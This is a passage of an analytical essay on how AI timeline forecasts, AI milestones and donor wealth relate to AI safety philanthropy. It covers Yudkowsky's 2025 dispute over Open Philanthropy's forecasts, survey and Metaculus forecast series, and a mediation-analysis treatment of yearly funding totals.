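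Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A foundation with $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, that gives away 5% a year would be left with $6 billion, and its annual giving would drop from $500 million to $300 million. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might be acceptable, because money for AI safety is worth much less if AI has stalled. That is reasonable if slow progress causes the crash, but not if the shares fall because a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival, which is the case Chen raises, since AI progress could then continue with less money for safety.

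Chinese researchers saw the same milestones as American researchers, and China has 539 billionaires. Yet independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Chinese law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the state wants them to deliver services rather than set agendas. Alarming AI results and private wealth don't produce a field like the American one unless donors are also free to fund it.

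### Acting ahead or catching up

In 2026, funders were late in preparing for AI agents that break into companies, because such agents already existed. Berger had acknowledged that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team started slowly before expanding in 2025. Funders could still be early in preparing for transformative AI, but they had far less time than the 20 years Karnofsky considered in 2016.

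An organisation that receives seed funding in October 2026 and needs 18 months to hire staff and settle on a plan would start full work in April 2028. It would then have about two years and eight months if AGI arrives at the end of 2030, or seven years and eight months if AGI arrives at the end of 2035. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, it would still be hiring. Some founders hope to move faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute aims to hire 10 to 30 people by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September.

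People who think the field is too small mostly say it lacks founders and staff rather than donations. Project Tailwind describes unsolved problems that "no one owns". Astral Codex Ten told readers that billionaires had covered most of the obvious causes, and that small donors could help most where institutional money can't go, such as political candidates. Senior staff at Coefficient Giving have tried to convey the urgency themselves. In *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026) explained to family and friends why he thinks AI could transform the world in the coming years.

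Others think the short forecasts are wrong. When Rosenfeld shared his letter on the Effective Altruism Forum as *A personal letter on transformative AI*, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed implications. The loser of such a bet would pay for a bad forecast, which funders rarely do.

Critics of 80,000 Hours had a different complaint, and some of it holds even if AGI is close. One argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work immediately, whether or not they accept the forecast. A broad careers service could reach these specialists, the critic said, but one devoted to AGI could not. Staff answered that they would keep the old material online and still cover such risks where AI affects them. But new researchers in other fields will need new advice, and a website built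 over 13 years is hard to replace if the forecast is wrong.

A commenter called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to return to its broader work if AI investment falls below a stated amount, or if models fail to reach a stated benchmark score by 2030, but left both numbers blank. 80,000 Hours had said that it planned to identify warning signs that its strategy was failing, but it gave no threshold in its announcement. The Future Fund, by contrast, had published the exact probabilities that would change its mind.

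## The 2025 dispute over which forecasts controlled the money

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy to correct a criticism he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had held bad forecasts about AI, let those forecasts control funding, and promoted them over better ones. Some replies describe how timelines entered grant decisions, something Open Philanthropy's shorter grant writeups rarely do.

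### The charge and the evidence that would defeat it

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky treated Cotra's 2020 report, with its median about 30 years away, as the centre of Open Philanthropy's position. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later. As an example of the organisation's thinking on the danger, he cited *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought Carlsmith had committed a "Multiple Stage Fallacy" by splitting a disaster into many steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them. Six steps at 60% each give just under 5%, while six at 80% give 26%, so underestimating each step a little lowers the final estimate a lot.

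Open Philanthropy staff had also told him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those premises.

Yudkowsky said he would accept strong or weak evidence either that people with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had held "decision-making power over the flow of substantial amounts of funding", or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation and publicity behind such views. He would not count internal debate, talks by invited dissenters or forum posts by mid-level staff.

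A public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, close to what Karnofsky had said in 2016, would not have been enough for Yudkowsky either. He compared it to a scene on a sinking ship. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats when a man in a more expensive suit announces that, on his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

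In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky counted only opinions from before ChatGPT, saying that its release had changed which opinions people could voice without losing status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had arrived at its earlier forecasts because they would be best received by the people its staff cared about. A short timeline stated in 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of how the organisation had reasoned in 2020.

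This standard is demanding but reasonable for a claim about control. Much of the dispute is about a case it leaves unclear, in which a grantmaker thinks AI will probably take 30 years but funds projects that matter most if it takes ten.

### What the staff believed

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter who claimed some knowledge beyond the public record conceded a large part of the charge. The commenter agreed that if one had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy as an organisation in about 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but said that this threw away "tons of detail". The concession carries some weight because the rest of the comment defends the organisation.

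One person wrote that many staff had put the median under 30 years and the risk above 10%. Another thought most people working on AI risk grants had rated the danger higher than Carlsmith did. MacAskill's impression was that people in Open Philanthropy's orbit generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report implied. Ord's 2017 exercise, which had a median of 2034, counters the part of the charge about Oxford, but its participants did not control Open Philanthropy's budget.

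These replies show that people close to funding decisions disagreed with the 30-year median. Yudkowsky had already said that evidence of such disagreement would not impress him. An adviser with a 15-year median could have decided a grant or only been present when it was discussed.

Karnofsky did have power over funding. In late 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover above 90% or below 10%, so he was unwilling to go below 10% himself. The person who quoted this statement thought it probably came too late for Yudkowsky's deadline. A commenter who was almost certainly Karnofsky, since he discussed revising such a range as his own, said his upper figure would now be nearer 50%.

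The public record supports Yudkowsky's memory of the leadership's timelines. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2060, a later date than Cotra's. The curve Beckstead described in September 2022, after he had left for the Future Fund, puts his median for AGI in the 2080s.

Beckstead is also a counterexample on the question of danger, because he was running the Future Fund when he published his 15% estimate, two months before ChatGPT's release. His example meets half of Yudkowsky's test for effective altruism in general, but not for Open Philanthropy.

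### What Open Philanthropy published

The main evidence that Open Philanthropy was working on shorter forecasts before ChatGPT is Tom Davidson's report on "takeoff speeds", or how quickly AI would go from useful to transformative. Davidson extended Cotra's model by letting AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The report came out about two months after ChatGPT, which was too late by Yudkowsky's rule.

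Someone who had helped engineer the model replied that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results, and had an almost final version well before ChatGPT was released. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy's large research reports usually took more than a year, including a slow round of expert review. This commenter considered and rejected the cynical explanation that the organisation had held the report back until short timelines became respectable.

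Cotra's August 2022 post supports this account with evidence from the time. She credits Davidson's research as part of her reason for moving her median to 2040, so his work was already changing a colleague's forecast three months before ChatGPT was released. It is less clear what median the spreadsheet gave in December 2021, or whether anybody consulted it when setting a budget.

Kannegieter gave Davidson five independent arguments for a later median, then posted them with Davidson's encouragement. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 recalculation in which John Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into Davidson's model and got an earlier date, 2030.

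The table lists the medians in the order they became public. The forecasts don't all concern the same kind of AI, so small differences between them mean little.

| Forecast | Public from | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's report | September 2020 | About 2050 |
| Estimate based on past research effort | 2021 | Much later than Cotra's, as a commenter recalled |
| Karnofsky's blog series | 2021 | About 2060 |
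| Cotra's revision | August 2022 | 2040 |
| Davidson's takeoff report | January 2023 | 2043 |

Only one of these medians was both less than 30 years away and public before ChatGPT, and Cotra gave it as her own view in a forum post. Staff often separated their personal views from the institution's in this way, as the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance work did in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Such disclaimers make it hard to say that the organisation promoted any forecast, but they also mean that it did not endorse a shorter one. Yudkowsky seems to be mostly right on the publicity half of his test.

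It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy promoted the longer forecast. The commenter who conceded the 30-year median didn't think the organisation had set out to promote it, and said the organisation published such reports to improve the general discussion. Cotton-Barratt also saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and let others examine the reasoning, though he admitted that publication by a large funder made this somewhat confusing. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but complained that they had not kept "what plays well with our funders and friends" out of their forecasts, or realised how hard that would be.

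Karnofsky used Cotra's analysis to persuade people. In an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared arguments about AI timelines to arguments among climate scientists. He wrote that the details can be intricate and depend on numbers nobody can estimate well, but that this is no reason to dismiss climatologists' views where, as a group, they depart from conventional wisdom. He was asking readers to take AI more seriously than most people did, so the image of the man in the expensive suit fits him poorly, even if Cotra's median forecast sounded complacent to Yudkowsky.

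### The comparison with superforecasters

Yudkowsky also suspected that outside forecasters had learned what kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy would reward, and pointed to the sceptical winners of its 2023 essay contest. He thought the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament might have learned this too.

One commenter answered with forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run. In 2020 Cotra publicly predicted $1 billion by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters predicted $35 million for 2024, $100 million for 2030 and $300 million for 2050. If they had been biasing their answers towards Open Philanthropy's views, they should have given much larger numbers. The simpler explanation is that they, like most people, badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

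The tournament's record supports this. Some participants argued for low figures because training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. The subject experts started with estimates well above the superforecasters', then lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate. The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Open Philanthropy said it had provided no funding specifically for it, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The institute may have hoped for that money during the tournament, but this seems an unlikely reason for the forecasters to disagree so sharply with Cotra about computing budgets.

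The comparison is a good answer to the suspicion about superforecasters, but it has almost no bearing on who controlled grants. A funder can expect faster progress than the superforecasters did and still have a median forecast that is far too late.

The same commenter said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually large returns by investing on the assumption that AI would progress faster than markets expected. If so, the advisers meant what they said about AI, since they risked money on it. But their investments are little evidence of which forecast was behind a grant.

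### What the grants assumed

The commenter who came closest to answering Yudkowsky's question about money wrote that Open Philanthropy's decisions depended heavily on how a project would perform if timelines were shorter than 30 years or the risk was above 10%, and that many staff thought they could help more in those cases. The commenter thought most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at those cases, but wasn't sure how to measure that. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the person who conceded the 30-year median made a similar point about technical research, saying that shorter timelines would have changed those grants little because people almost always want to act on the more urgent possibility.

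Older documents give this some support. Open Philanthropy justified the size of its 2017 grant to OpenAI partly by a scenario it called "sooner than expected", and the same scenario had counted against MIRI in 2016. But the conversations Yudkowsky remembers must have happened later, after Cotra had written her report, and its reasons could have changed by then.

A grantmaker can plan for early arrival without expecting it. Suppose one grantmaker gives early arrival a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, and both think a dollar does five times as much good if AI comes early. Early arrival then accounts for about 56% of a dollar's expected value for the first and about 88% for the second. If they divide their budgets in those proportions, both aim most of their money at early arrival, but the first keeps 44% for later dates and the second only 12%. A claim about where "most" of the money went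 can therefore be true even if the longer median had a large effect on the rest. The multiple of five is also open to dispute, as Forethought has argued about takeover risk and large funders.

The commenter also limited this defence to technical research. Cotra's 2021 remarks about slower programmes suggest that field-building may depend more on the date.

Yudkowsky thought the funder's expectations could harm even the technical work. If grantmakers told researchers that AI was probably many years away and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, he expected the papers to do more harm than good. A commenter replied that this was a poor model of the staff's attitudes, and that in the ship comparison, the man in the suit would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly. That correction is fair, but a funder can pay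 for work that prepares for early arrival and still lead recipients to regard it as unlikely.

Moskovitz had the clearest power over total funding, but he described his move towards shorter timelines only after ChatGPT and gave no median. Yudkowsky's test of control over Open Philanthropy's money, read strictly, has not been met. His larger claim, that the 30-year median controlled the funding, also lacks good evidence, because the people who describe the technical grants say they planned for an earlier date.

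### Memory and interest

Nearly all of this testimony concerns events at least three years old, and some of it goes back to 2017. Yudkowsky is recalling oral remarks by unnamed staff. He describes himself as an outsider who did not engage much with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause. He also has a personal stake in Cotra's report having been both wrong and influential, because he co-founded MIRI, which wanted more money than Open Philanthropy gave it, and he publicly attacked the report in 2021. However, he publicly invited correction, which he would have had less reason to do if he only wanted to win the argument.

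The people who replied also have a stake in the dispute. Some had worked with Open Philanthropy or advised it, and by late 2025 it was embarrassing to have expected AI in the 2050s. Yudkowsky's reason for ignoring opinions formed after ChatGPT applies equally to memories reported after ChatGPT, since someone who privately wavered between 2035 and 2055 may now remember having expected AI in 2035.

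At least one recollection was checked against a written record. Yudkowsky seems to have said that forecasters gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter found in the tournament report that the superforecasters' 5th percentile was 2025, which implies a chance of at least 5%. If that was the forecast he meant, he remembered the forecasters as more wrong than they were.

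### What the dispute means for the anticipation account

Yudkowsky's charge and most of the replies are compatible with the anticipation account. Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy prepared for the wrong date and too mild a danger. The insiders say its median forecast was late, but it put most of its effort into the chance of early arrival. The two sides disagree about which part of the forecast determined the funding and whether the forecast was good.

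That second disagreement is still open. Another participant, titotal, pointed out that neither AGI nor the catastrophe has happened, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. Barnett thought a median near 2050 was still reasonable for Cotra's actual target, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and gave his own median as about 2045. Someone else recalled that in 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. This person argued that if AI capable of that arrives after 2037, Cotra's forecast will have been closer than the one implied by Yudkowsky's bet. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that he had called her timeline too long only because people insist on being told which way an estimate is wrong.

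If Open Philanthropy's staff settled on a median partly because their donors and friends could accept it, as he claims, the forecast was not an independent cause of the spending, which would damage the anticipation account. The organisation would have funded AI safety as far as its social circle allowed and chosen a forecast to match. ChatGPT would then have changed the funding by changing what respectable people could say, which is closer to the direct-response account.

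The social pressure Cotra described in 2022 is some evidence against this. It came mostly from friends with short timelines, so it should have pushed her 2020 forecast to a date before 2050. But she expected most economists and machine learning researchers to object that her forecast was too early, so a date in the middle could still have been the most comfortable choice.

Both sides agree that forecasts mattered, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Yudkowsky and the people who answered him have spent years arguing about AI timelines, and are likely to look for a forecast behind a grant before they look at staff numbers or share prices. Cotra's August 2022 revision is a problem for both sides. It moved her median date earlier and also raised her probability of early arrival, so spending should have risen whichever of the two controlled it, but a shortage of grantmaking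 capacity kept the budget flat.

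## Forecast series as a measurable link between milestones and funding

Yudkowsky and the people who answered him in 2025 relied mostly on memory, but researchers can examine the same question using dated forecasts and grant totals. If AI milestones raised funding by changing forecasts, forecasts should change after milestones and funding should change after forecasts. *Mediation analysis* is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the forecast.

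### How mediation analysis works

In its simplest form, the method uses two equations:

forecast = a × milestone

funding = c × milestone + b × forecast

"Forecast" here means the number of years by which people's median date moves earlier. A milestone of a given size moves that date earlier by a years. Each year of that shift leads to b in funding, comparing cases with the same milestone, and the milestone leads to c in funding even if the forecast doesn't change. The effect through forecasts is a × b, and the total effect is c + a × b.

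Suppose each year's milestones get a score from 0 to 10. Each point moves the median forecast two years earlier (a = 2), and each year of that shift adds $5 million to funding (b = 5). Each point also adds $15 million in other ways, such as by attracting better applicants (c = 15). A score of 3 therefore moves the median six years earlier, which adds $30 million, and adds $45 million in other ways. Forecasts account for 40% of the $75 million increase. An analyst who ignored milestones would attribute the full $75 million to the six-year shift and estimate b at 12.5, two and a half times its true value.

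The forecast-update account implies that a and b are both large and c is small. The direct-response account implies that c is large and b is close to zero. The anticipation account implies that b is large, but a matters little because the forecast came first. The donor-wealth account needs an extra term in the second equation.

If every year looked like this example, an analyst couldn't recover the true values of b and c, because the forecast would always move by exactly twice the milestone score. Setting b = 12.5 and c = 0 would fit the data equally well. To estimate b and c separately, an analyst needs years when forecasts moved without a milestone or didn't move after one.

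### The expert surveys

The longest public series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The project asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, uses a stricter version of Müller and Bostrom's definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people.

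The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for high-level machine intelligence come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round. The last column gives answers to a different question, about when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
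|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the period of AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3, the main forecast date moved only two years earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed between surveys. In a separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), newly contacted researchers gave a date of 2060, while the combined date from researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076. For AI researchers as a group, *a* seems to have been close to zero before 2022, and it may have been negative for those who answered twice.

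On the question about occupations, by contrast, the forecast date moved about 27 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. An analyst using that column would conclude that the milestones of 2016 to 2022 made researchers expect advanced AI later. The gap between the two questions, which Yudkowsky pointed out in 2017, was still 56 years in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes the gap of about 69 years in the 2023 survey but mistakenly attributes Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to that survey. An analyst joining several surveys into one series could easily make the same mistake.

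The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Publications give 2058 or 2061 for the 2016 survey and 2059 or 2060 for the 2022 survey. These discrepancies are as large as the change between the two surveys.

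The median forecast dropped by 12 or 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which is too much for processing to explain, and the drop came after ChatGPT and GPT-4. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. A funder who gives extra weight to early arrival, as Cotton-Barratt recommended, would therefore have learned less from the survey than the change in the median suggests.

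Survey respondents also estimated the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 10% in 2024. It stayed the same in 2023, when the respondents' forecast dates moved a long way, and doubled in 2024, when the dates moved much less. A funder could respond to either change, so in a model that includes only dates, a response to the danger estimate would wrongly appear as a direct effect of milestones.

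The publication of the latest survey also can't have influenced the 2025 grants. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. By then, Coefficient Giving had doubled its yearly AI commitments.

### The Metaculus fall of spring 2022

Metaculus updates continuously, so it avoids this delay. In January 2020 a user, Anthony (2020), posted a question on when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive, meaning a single system that can do several things, including passing a kind of Turing test, scoring well on a university entrance exam and playing a video game. A harder question, about the first "general AI system", opened that August.

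According to a reader of Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2032 in August 2020 and rose to 2047 by October 2021. It had dropped to 2036 by 12 April 2022, and to 2033 within another week. The date in the title of a blog post from that week, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), was later changed to 2029.

In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander called this the sharpest correction in the question's history and matched it to three AI results: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from text; Google's language model PaLM; and DeepMind's Chinchilla. But he didn't think these were bigger advances than GPT-3, and found it odd that they had halved the predicted time remaining. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Gwern noted that the median had stopped rising around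 December 2021, before any of the three results, and he couldn't think of anything that happened then to explain it.

Alexander's alternative explanation was social influence. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had posted at the start of April that he expected humanity to fail. Alexander thought the post contained little new information about dates but affected people strongly, and he worried about an information cascade.

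New forecasters may also have shifted the median without anyone changing their mind. Basil Halperin pointed out that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave early dates and everyone counted equally, the new median would fall at the original group's 38th percentile. Metaculus also gives recent predictions more weight, so the effect could have been larger. The expert surveys have a similar problem, since the forecasts of people who answered twice moved in the opposite direction from the overall forecast.

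It is hard to find any funding that followed this drop. The FTX-funded Future Fund had opened in February, two months earlier. In August, Cotra said that a shortage of grantmaking capacity kept Open Philanthropy's AI budget where it was.

The earlier rise in funding is even harder to explain by public forecasts. Between August 2020 and October 2021, the Metaculus median moved 15 years later, although Gwern thought 2021 was full of results that supported the scaling hypothesis. That shift should have made a funder following Metaculus feel less urgency, but in 2021 Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support for CHAI, gave over $9 million to Redwood Research and invited proposals for alignment research.

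ChatGPT moved this series much less than that spring's results did. On 31 October 2022 the median was 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and on 9 December it was 30 October 2027, according to *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). ChatGPT came out between those dates, so it moved the median by little more than a year at most. Britain announced its £100 million taskforce less than five months later. This large amount of new money followed only a small change in the public forecast, which fits the direct-response account, although ministers may have had their own forecasts.

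### Later dates while AI improved

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved later again between 2025 and 2026. An undated copy of Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives 11 December 2026, with a quarter of the probability before 10 September 2025, so the copy probably predates September 10, 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list gave 23 August 2028. AI systems improved greatly in between, which seems to imply that *a* was negative.

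Most of the change could have come from the passage of time. The older copy put a 75% chance on arrival by October 2029. By late July 2026, a forecaster who agreed with it would have had about 42% of her probability on dates that had already passed. If she removed those dates and otherwise kept her opinion, her new median would be around May 2029. The actual median was nine months earlier, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about progress even though their published date moved 20 months later. This calculation is approximate because it spreads the probability evenly between the few dates on the page. Analysts should still compare each forecast with what the previous one would have become through the passage of time alone, rather than with the previous date.

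The question's wording also matters, because it requires one system that can do all the tasks and someone to test it on them. A developer with no interest in the video game could build a far more capable system without resolving the question.

The forecast for the harder question also moved later at first. An undated copy of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives April 2030, but a copy from late October 2025 gives June 2033. Longterm Wiki recorded April 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March, and Metaculus's own list had October 2032 in July. Across the dated records, the forecast moved slightly earlier, as one would expect if forecasters were learning from progress.

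Some individual forecasters moved further. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Their timelines shortened only slightly in the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the project published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) and subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

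Panels organised by the Forecasting Research Institute give much later dates. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters put advanced AI at 2060 and experts at 2046. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also reports the tournament's estimate of a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. A funder worried about "transformative AI" might reasonably use either the dates or the growth estimate, with very different results.

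The institute began a regular panel in June 2025 and had completed three rounds of questions when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) appeared. In June 2026, the panel's median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That is later than AI Impacts' date from December 2024, but the definitions and the people differ, so the gap doesn't show that experts had lengthened their timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates in recent years but none was especially reliable.

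### What the yearly funding totals count

Funding is as hard to combine into one series as the forecasts are. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several early estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate effective altruist spending at about $40 million in 2019. Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

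These figures can't all count grants in the year a funder made them. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was $30 million, over three times the estimate for the whole field that year, and its 2019 grant to CSET was $55 million. Both covered several years, so the estimates must spread such grants over those years or exclude some of them, and either choice affects when funding seems to rise.

The overview's yearly chart counts each Open Philanthropy grant in full in the year it was awarded, which makes the totals jump. The mean grant is $1.67 million and the median is $257,000, so a few large grants dominate. For example, CHAI's renewal, which the overview puts at $11 million, adds that whole sum to 2021 but would add $2.2 million a year if spread over its five years. The jump comes from the accounting method, so attributing it to that year's AI results would be misleading.

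Funding totals for the same year also differ between sources. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's own figure was $168 million, perhaps because the organisation used a broader definition of AI safety or included grants missing from its public database.

The largest discrepancy is a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which the overview leaves out of its chart. Counting it as 2021 funding would make that year larger than 2025, when nine major funders gave about $540 million. A reader of the overview assumed that the institute could convert the gift into about $300 million and spend $30 million a year, but doubted that it would spend nearly that much. The gift can be explained without timeline forecasts, and it came when Metaculus users were moving their dates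 later.

### The combined table

The table lists milestones alongside forecasts and funding. "Survey" means the date for high-level machine intelligence, and "weak" and "general" refer to the two Metaculus questions. The last column is needed because almost every row counts something different.

| Year | Main milestones | Median date | AI safety money | What the money figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
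| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Survey: 2061 | $6.1 million | Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI, MIRI and AI Impacts |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | – | $9 million | Estimated spending by the whole field |
| 2018 | OpenAI's first GPT model | – | – | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Separate survey: 2060 | $40 million | Estimated effective altruist spending |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Weak: 2032 (August) | $10–50 million | Ord's range for spending on AI risk |
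| 2021 | Codex | Weak: 2047 (October) | $41 million | Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI and Redwood, and two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla, ChatGPT | Survey: 2059. Weak: 2033 (April), 2027 (December). Tournament: 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) | $32 million | Future Fund grants, February to August |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Survey: 2047 | $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, by an outside count |
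| 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Survey: 2042 | $81 million; $168 million | The same three funders; Open Philanthropy's own count of its commitments |
| 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | General: 2033 (October) | $351 million; $540 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments; nine funders |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6; agents break into Hugging Face | General: 2032 (July). Weak: 2028 (July). Expert panel: 2050 | Over $1 billion; $1.8 billion | Expected by Coefficient Giving; expected by nine funders |

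Over these ten years, funding grew by a factor of hundreds, and most of the forecast dates in the survey series moved earlier. These trends would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated, because most series that trend over the same period do. A better test of a link is whether funding changed most when forecasts did.

The years 2023 and 2024 offer the best comparison because the same source counts the same three funders. The survey's forecast date moved five years earlier, and the funders' combined giving rose from about $80.3 million to $80.8 million, or $0.1 million for each year of shortening. Open Philanthropy's giving rose by $17.6 million, or $3.5 million for each year, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave much less than before, so the total barely changed. The estimate is therefore 35 times larger for the largest funder alone than for all three, even before accounting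 for milestones or donors' wealth.

### Where the assumptions fail

There are far too few observations to estimate the funding equation. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, which gives three changes in its series. The equation needs values for b and c, and usually a constant for growth that would have happened anyway. With all three, it can fit three changes perfectly, whatever the true causes were. Filling the gaps with Metaculus dates would give about ten yearly points but mix different kinds of AI and different groups of people. Adding wealth to the equation and allowing a year or two for grants to respond would use up most of those points.

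An analyst also has to rate the size of each milestone. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked the expert survey's predictions for 32 narrower achievements, found that even deciding when AI first managed some of them was hard and subjective. Comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and AlphaGo is harder. An analyst may also score a milestone higher because they know how much funding rose afterwards.

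Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing left out of the equations affects both the forecast and the funding. Donor wealth may not change what forecasters think, but it can rise in the same years as their predicted dates move earlier. With so few years of data, that overlap distorts the estimate nearly as much as a common cause would. In the invented example, suppose gains in donors' shares add $42 million to funding in the one year when the median moves six years earlier. An analyst who leaves out wealth would attribute that money to the forecast and estimate b at $12 million rather than $5 million.

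A milestone can also increase a funder's wealth, as when a new model raises the value of Good Ventures' Anthropic shares. In the two equations, c includes this effect along with the extra applicants and public concern, so a large c would not by itself support the direct-response account.

Funders can also influence the forecast series. The FTX Future Fund gave $250,000 towards AI Impacts' survey in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI Impacts $341,000 the next year. Open Philanthropy has supported both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. These grants don't imply that funders determined the survey answers, but three of the four AI Impacts surveys date from 2022 or later, when more money was available. Public forecasts are therefore most plentiful in the years when funding was already high.

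The most serious problem is that grantmakers may not use these forecasts. Ord's private exercise in 2017 had a median of 2034, while the latest expert survey at the time gave 2061. Karnofsky had given much more weight to a few advisers than to surveys. Portfolio reports that the latest survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents. These researchers are among the people whose opinions funders have valued most.

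Using the wrong forecast tends to favour the direct-response account. Suppose a funder's private median moves ten years earlier between 2016 and 2022, and each year of that shift adds $5 million to her budget, for a total of $50 million in new grants. An analyst who uses the expert survey sees a shift of only two years. If he keeps b at 5, he attributes $10 million to forecasts and the other $40 million to milestones, even though the milestones affected the budget only by changing her forecast.

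### Using the funder's own probabilities

Open Philanthropy's own estimates are a better candidate for the link. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra estimated about 15% in 2020 and revised this to 35% in 2022. All three estimates concern the same year and roughly the same event, so they can be compared without adjusting for different dates. They also address the chance of early arrival, which Open Philanthropy said mattered most to its decisions, and they come from people whose job was to help direct its money.

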